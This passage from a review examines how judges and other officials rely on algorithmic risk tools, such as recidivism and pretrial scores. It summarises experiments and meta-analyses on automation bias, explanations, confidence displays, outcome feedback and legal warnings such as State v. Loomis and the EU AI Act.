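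An override can also reflect bias, which may look like any of the other reasons. Grimon and Mills cite Albright's Kentucky study as an example of overrides that reinforce existing biases. A judge who detains a black defendant when the tool recommends release may sincerely cite extra information. Researchers can test that explanation only by checking, over many cases, whether such overrides predicted behaviour better than the tool did.

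Agreement is just as ambiguous as a sign of trust. The Dane County judge would have agreed with most of the PSA's recommendations without seeing them, and a Virginia judge who diverts a low-scoring offender may only want protection from blame. The Colorado teams mostly did not follow their score but still made good use of it. Rates of overriding and agreement, though easy to count, are therefore poor measures of trust in the field.

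### How a trial can change the reliance it measures

Officials may also rely on a tool more or less in a trial than they would in regular use. In Dane County, the judge saw the PSA in only half of the cases. Raji and Liu argue that a judge who values consistency might then ignore it altogether, to treat all defendants by the same standard. If the score came with every case, the same judge might rely on it more.

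They express this as a simple model of the chance that a judge defers to the tool when the two disagree:

chance of deferring = b + a × share of cases that come with a score

Suppose that b is 0.2 and a is 0.4. The judge defers in 40 per cent of disagreements during the trial, but would defer in 60 per cent if every case had a score. If always following the tool would raise the detention rate by 10 percentage points, the trial will show an increase of 4 points, while regular use would produce an increase of 6.

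The bias can also go the other way, so that the trial overstates how much a judge will defer later. In Raji and Liu's other two models, described earlier, judges defer less often as they see more "high risk" labels or more errors. A judge who sees only half of the scores sees fewer of both, and so defers more often during the trial than later.

In Raji and Liu's simulations with the Dane County data, changing how the scores were distributed among judges altered the estimated effect on decisions up to tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Non-white women made up only 8 per cent of the cases, so the estimate for them was probably unstable to begin with.

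Imai and colleagues tested whether seeing the PSA in one case affected the judge's later decisions, and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that this test could not have detected the problem they describe. The test varies the order in which cases with and without a score could have come, but keeps the share with a score at half.

One solution is to randomise judges instead of cases, so that some always see the score and others never do. This requires many judges, because judges differ in severity and a few unusually harsh ones could distort the comparison. Dane County's trial had only one judge, so it could not have used this design.

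The Colorado trial has the same weakness, since the same workers dealt with families with and without scores. If they learned something from the scores and applied it to the other families, the trial would understate the tool's benefit. Grimon and Mills tested for a related effect by comparing days when many of the reported families had scores with days when few did. They found no sign that the share of families with scores affected the control group. An advantage of their test is that exposure did vary, but the estimates were imprecise and could not detect habits that built up over months.

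### Few signs of automation bias

Legal scholars have worried that judges will accept a tool's advice instead of examining the case themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence of such overreliance in the studies they review. They cite the frequent overrides and the Virginia tool's declining influence as reasons to dismiss this worry.

Frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias, because a judge who rejects half of a tool's recommendations might still accept the other half without reading the file. A better test is whether officials make more mistakes when they can see the tool's output, and in Dane County the judge did not make significantly more. De-Arteaga's screeners followed wrong scores less readily than right ones, which also counts against automation bias, because people who had stopped checking other information would have followed both equally.

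When the Dane County judge saw the PSA and disagreed with it, the judge's decision was usually the more lenient one, even though a judge who fears blame should be most reluctant to reject a harsh recommendation. Virginia judges mostly departed from their tool towards harsher decisions, rejecting 56 per cent of its recommendations for diversion. The PSA tended to be harsher than the judge who used it, while Virginia's tool recommended leniency for people whom the guidelines would have sent to jail or prison. Officials in both places seem to have kept largely to their own standards of severity.

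These findings come from settings that make automation bias less likely. The Dane County judge had other information about each defendant, and several colleagues in Colorado discussed every family. An official who worked alone, with little time and no other source of information, might behave more like the students who followed wrong instructions in Skitka's simulated flights.

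## Which methods bring trust into line with reliability

There is more to gain from improving discrimination, people's ability to tell a model's good advice from its bad, than from changing how often they follow the model. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets on people who received a model's advice on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a mole is cancerous or whether an offender will be rearrested. Person and model disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the model was right in 21 of those. People adopted the model's answer in 34 per cent of the disagreements where it was right and in 20 per cent of those where it was wrong.

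The researchers used signal detection theory to separate people's ability to judge advice from their general willingness to follow it. The function z converts a rate into a distance from 50 per cent on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations:

discrimination = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

For the combined data, this gives −0.41 − (−0.84) = 0.43. Someone who couldn't tell right from wrong advice would score 0, and someone who followed 84 per cent of the right advice and 16 per cent of the wrong would score 2.

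At these rates, people got 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements right. If they had followed the model much more often, with no better discrimination between its right and wrong advice, they would have got about 21 right. Perfect discrimination would have raised this to 34, but rearrest is too unpredictable for anyone to achieve that. A method that only increases reliance could add about four correct decisions per 100 cases, and any further gain would require better discrimination.

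### Letting people adjust the forecast

People who reject a model after seeing it err may object less to its errors than to being unable to correct them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this idea in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to their earlier experiments. Participants knew the model's average error and chose whether their pay would depend on its forecasts or their own. Some could use the model only if they left its forecasts unchanged, while others could make limited changes.

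| Share who chose the model | Students, laboratory | Airline passengers, online | Students, online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No changes allowed | 32% | 47% | 47% |
| Small change to every forecast | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 71% (up to 10 or 5 percentiles), 68% (up to 2) |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 77% | not tested |

Letting people move a forecast by even 2 percentiles out of 100 made them much more likely to choose the model. Those who could make small changes to every forecast were also more accurate on average, mainly because more of them used the model. Letting people change ten forecasts by any amount improved accuracy less reliably. In the airline task it did not improve accuracy, partly because some people made large changes.

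In a fourth study, the researchers assigned each of 818 people a way of using the model for the first ten forecasts, then told everyone how large the errors had been. Only people who could not change the model's forecasts became significantly less satisfied and less confident, although their forecasts had been slightly more accurate than the others'. For the next ten forecasts, 12 per cent of this group chose to use the model unaltered, compared with 30 per cent of those who had been able to make changes.

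Letting people make limited adjustments to a model's forecasts raises their reliance on it without helping them tell when it is reliable. In the second round, people who made limited adjustments missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, and people who left the forecasts alone missed by 18.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extra reliance helped because people who used only their own forecasts missed by 24.5 percentiles. The method would not stop people from adopting a model that forecast less accurately than they did.

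A tight limit could also block the most useful corrections. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies showing that experts' large adjustments improved a model's forecasts but their small ones did not. Similarly, a judge who learns that a defendant has just threatened a witness needs to depart far from the score.

### Showing how sure the model is

A confidence level for each case could improve discrimination by showing people which recommendations to doubt. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested a version of this with 1,058 online participants who guessed people's ages from photographs. The model was about as accurate as a person. Some participants saw a single predicted age, while others saw a range and learned that a wider range meant less certainty.

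People's guesses were off by an average of 10.0 years without the model, 8.4 with its single prediction and 8.0 with the range. The difference between the single prediction and the range was not significant. When the human guess was good and the model's was poor, the single prediction made people significantly less accurate, but the range did not. This pattern would be expected if the range helped people judge when to rely on the model, but the evidence is weak because the researchers tested many conditions and types of case.

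A recidivism report could do the same by printing the model's probability. If the probabilities are well calibrated, a prediction of reoffending based on a risk of 52 per cent is little better than a coin toss, while one based on 90 per cent deserves far more weight.

### Requiring a first answer or a delay

If people accept advice because they haven't thought about the case, making them think first should help. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of doing this, which they called cognitive forcing: requiring a first answer, enforcing a wait, and showing advice only on request. These reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs may have made people follow all advice less often, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

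Other results suggest that requiring people to answer before they see the model's prediction has little effect on accuracy. Chu and colleagues found an average error of 8.5 years when people guessed first and 8.4 years when they saw the prediction immediately. Green and Chen found a small improvement in estimates of pretrial risk, and Fogliato and colleagues found none in yes-or-no predictions of rearrest.

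### Explanations

Chu and colleagues tested whether people notice when an explanation shows that a model reached its answer for a bad reason. Some participants saw the predicted age with a map of the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the model. Others saw it with a map from a faulty model that often relied on the background, or with a map of random spots away from the face.

The bad maps did not significantly reduce accuracy or move people's guesses further from the model's. People rated how easy to understand and reasonable the explanations were, giving the real maps 5.4 out of 7 and the random ones 4.7. One participant noticed that the model had done badly at finding facial features, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This person judged the model by whether its answers looked right, as people often do when they can't see outcomes.

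Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, studied explanations of pretrial risk. They asked 559 online participants to rate how likely each of 30 Broward County defendants was to commit another crime before trial. Some participants saw only the defendant's profile, and others also saw a model's score. The rest saw the score with one of two kinds of explanation:

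- **Reasons for the score:** a list of facts that had pushed it above or below the average.
- **Alternative cases:** three altered versions of the defendant, for example with fewer past convictions, whom the model would have placed in the opposite risk category.

Each kind had a full version and a selective one. The table shows how much of the accuracy gap between unaided participants and the model each group closed.

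| What participants saw | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- |
| Score only | 56% |
| Score and all reasons | 54% |
| Score and the main reason in each direction | 47% |
| Score and varied alternative cases | 45% |
| Score and alternatives that changed only age, past convictions or charge severity | 38% |

No explanation significantly improved accuracy over the score alone. Participants found most of the explanations moderately useful, but those who found them more useful did not perform better.

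The varied alternative cases were the only explanation that made participants significantly more accurate on the model's false positives and false negatives. These participants probably relied on the model somewhat less in general. If they had become better at telling its correct scores from its wrong ones, their overall accuracy should also have risen, unless they had become worse at using the correct ones. Some found the alternatives irrelevant because the cases showed how the model might have reached a different answer, but not why it had reached this one.

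#### Explaining a model's bias

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried to make people treat defendants more equally by showing them a chart of the model's ethnic bias. Their 48 participants granted or denied parole in fictional cases based on Broward County records. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a simulated AI's recommendations and 32 with recommendations and bias charts, in varying order.

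The charts did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI (57 per cent with charts, 59 per cent without), and accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent throughout. The average difference between a participant's accuracy for black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when participants decided alone, 17 when they used the AI, and 11 when they used the AI with the charts. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

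Chance could explain most or all of this fall. A person who judges four black and four white candidates will often do better with one group by luck, and the luck evens out over more cases. If every participant were 60 per cent accurate for both groups, the average difference in measured accuracy between the groups would still be about 27 percentage points with 8 decisions, 19 with 16 and 14 with 32. The researchers say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions, but the differences expected by chance are very close to those the study found.

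In any case, the study could not have shown people getting better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, because the charts held no clue to which were wrong. The researchers generated the charts from random numbers and made half of the recommendations right.

### Arguments from a language model

A language model can write explanations in plain English even when nobody can inspect the prediction model. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, since overtaken by much stronger models, to suggest how each fact about a defendant might support a prediction about reoffending. The predictions were right 62 per cent of the time. Showing the arguments one by one in random order or all together made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. This is unsurprising, because GPT-4 had to justify the prediction whether it was right or wrong.

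The researchers then built an algorithm to choose the arguments. It first estimates what the person would decide alone, then combines this with the model's prediction to produce a best guess. It shows the arguments most likely to move the person towards that guess, and stops when more would not help. When the prediction was right, 50 per cent of the chosen arguments supported it, compared with 37 per cent when it was wrong.

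Participants who saw the chosen arguments followed significantly fewer wrong predictions of reoffending than people who saw only the prediction, and did not reject significantly more correct ones. They were also more accurate than people who saw arguments chosen in other ways. Compared with showing the prediction alone, Li and colleagues found a significant gain in accuracy when people predicted income, but not when they predicted reoffending.

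This method improves discrimination because the algorithm chooses an answer and then shows people the evidence that will push them towards it. They may therefore learn little about when to trust the prediction model. Li and colleagues warn that somebody could use the same method to push judges towards harsher decisions about a particular group.

### Help fitted to the user

Some people accept wrong advice far more readily than others, so one format may not suit everyone. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested tailoring assistance to the individual in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. Participants chose medicines for fictional aliens by solving logic puzzles against the clock. The researchers included questions with deliberately wrong advice to identify who overrelied. After two of these questions, they could predict with 92 per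 cent accuracy whether a participant was in the half who overrelied more. Adding personality traits or response times did not improve the prediction.

In the main experiment, with 526 people, overreliers in the personalised group saw advice only when the AI was certain, while the others in that group nearly always saw it at once. Overreliers with personalised help scored 3 percentage points above the AI, while overreliers who always saw its advice at once scored 3 points below it. People who did not overrely gained nothing from personalisation, and the improvement across all participants was not significant.

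The system withheld wrong advice, so the overreliers improved without having to get better at spotting it. It could do this because the experimenters had made the AI uncertain whenever its answer was wrong. A recidivism tool has no such perfect warning sign. Test questions might still help in training, where a court could give judges false scores for closed cases without harming anyone.

### Outcome feedback

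People can learn which advice to doubt if they find out afterwards whether it was right. Few experiments give them this feedback, which may partly explain why studies of human-AI decisions have been discouraging. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor confidence levels reliably solved this problem.

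Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found that the typical participant attended one session, had no practice, made about 30 decisions and was never told the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback to any participants.

The table shows their estimates, in standard deviations, of how much better or worse the person and AI did together than the better of the two did alone. The brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

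| | Without feedback | With feedback | Estimated difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

The differences don't exactly match the other two columns because the researchers averaged over many statistical models. Across all studies, the evidence that feedback matters is weak, because the data are only 2.4 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. For studies with explanations, the ratio is 21. Feedback made no detectable difference in studies without explanations.

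#### Why feedback and explanations might work together

When people see both a tool's explanations and the actual outcomes, they can learn which reasons tend to lead to wrong ratings. Suppose a judge sees that a tool has rated several defendants high risk mainly because of their age. Without outcomes, the explanation can only make the ratings seem more or less convincing. A judge who also learns the outcomes may discover that such ratings are often wrong, and rely on them less in future. This improves discrimination, meaning the ability to tell correct ratings from incorrect ones, whereas feedback on overall accuracy mostly shows how often to follow the tool.

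Learning such a rule takes many cases. In the earlier example, the model was right in 80 per cent of disagreements about defendants under 25 and 45 per cent of those about older defendants. A participant who made 30 decisions and disagreed with the model in 40 per cent of them would see only about six disagreements for each age group. The model would be right in about five of the six about younger defendants and three of the six about older ones, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The typical experiment is therefore too short for participants to learn even this strong pattern reliably.

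#### Limits of the comparison

None of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason, such as easier tasks. Berger, Burton and colleagues repeated the analysis, controlling for each characteristic that Vaccaro's team had considered, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But this cannot rule out unrecorded differences between the studies. The estimate for feedback combined with explanations is based on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero.

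Most studies also reported only average performance across early and later decisions, which understates the eventual effect of feedback if people improve with practice. In an analysis of individual decisions from three studies with available data, people learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to guide them.

Experiments on outcome feedback give mixed results. Green and Chen found that showing the outcome after each estimate removed almost all the benefit of a pretrial risk tool, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues detected no effect of feedback on reliance. The trivia teams studied by Gor and colleagues became much better at choosing between two AIs over several rounds. These results fit the view of Berger, Burton and colleagues that feedback helps when it is accurate and prompt and people have useful clues, but not when it is noisy or late. Trivia players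 can examine why an answer is right or wrong, while one defendant's outcome is weak evidence of whether a risk estimate was accurate.

Feedback on recidivism might therefore work better when it covers groups of cases. A training course could show a judge 50 closed cases with similar scores and then reveal how many of the defendants reoffended. The course would still lack outcomes for defendants whom courts had detained, and it would need enough cases to show when the tool does badly.

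### Replacing the adviser

If people are poor at judging advice, a court could avoid asking them to do it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose an alternative that they call a hybrid confirmation tree. One person and the model judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without knowing the model's answer. With h for each person's accuracy and m for the model's, and assuming independent errors,

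accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h)

The first term covers cases where the first person and the model are both right. The other two terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that answer. This is a majority vote of two people and a model, except that the second person votes only when the first person and the model disagree.

The researchers simulated the procedure by recombining answers that people had already given without advice. It was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points on average. It did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all of which involved fake hotel reviews. People alone were right about those reviews only 51 per cent of the time, so they made poor tiebreakers.

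Almost all of the gain came from using the model's answers more often. When the model was right and the first person disagreed, the second person sided with it 71 per cent of the time, about twice as often as people accepted such advice. When the model was wrong, the second person rejected it only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people who received advice. By the discrimination formula given earlier in this section, the tiebreakers score 0.48, only slightly higher than the 0.43 for people who received advice. In the combined data, the tiebreakers got about 21 of the 34 disagreements right, no more than if they had always followed the model.

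The procedure also lets people form their opinions without the model's influence, and nobody has to know beforehand whether the model is better than they are. It does require a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. A court could use a more experienced judge for these, which should also make the decisions more accurate. But in recidivism experiments, people are typically right 60 per cent of the time and the model 70 per cent. With these figures, the formula gives an accuracy of 69.6 per cent, so the court would pay for many second opinions and do no better than the model alone.

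### Whether less aversion means better decisions

Many researchers have tried to get people to use algorithms more, assuming that the algorithm is better. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small (0.23), but changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm had a larger effect (0.55). Capogrosso and colleagues consider it especially promising to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful, or to describe the task as more objective.

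These figures measure willingness to use an algorithm, and say nothing about the quality of the resulting decisions. The two are connected by how often the algorithm is right when it disagrees with the person. If q is that share, and people follow more of its yes-or-no recommendations without becoming better at choosing which,

gain in correct decisions per extra recommendation followed = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

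When q is 62.5 per cent, as in the example of one hundred cases, following 20 more recommendations adds five correct decisions. At 50 per cent it adds none, and at 40 per cent it results in four fewer. Dietvorst's participants gained from adjusting forecasts because the model was much better than they were. In Dane County, following the PSA every time would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed, so reducing the judge's aversion to it could have made decisions worse.

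Telling people that a tool is popular, or that a task is objective, could reduce aversion to a bad model as easily as to a good one.

### Legal warnings

Courts and legislators have mostly relied on warnings. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that includes the scores must caution the judge that:

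- the company treats the method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the facts;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether they disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- they compare defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
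- the designers developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These cautions give a judge good reasons to trust COMPAS less for some purposes. But the same text appears with every score, so it cannot show which scores are wrong. At most it might lower reliance overall, and a judge who sees it several times a day may stop reading it. None of the experiments described here tested such a warning. The rule that the score must not determine the sentence could have more effect, although a judge can usually find other reasons for a decision that the score has influenced.

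The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk systems to design them so that the people who oversee them can interpret the output correctly and override it. The design must also help those people "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk systems include certain tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

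The provision requires that people can be aware of automation bias but does not limit how many wrong recommendations they may follow. It also doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which was more common in the data that Berger, Analytis and colleagues combined. An official who responds to a warning about overreliance by following all recommendations less often, whether right or wrong, might make worse decisions if the tool is usually right when the two disagree.
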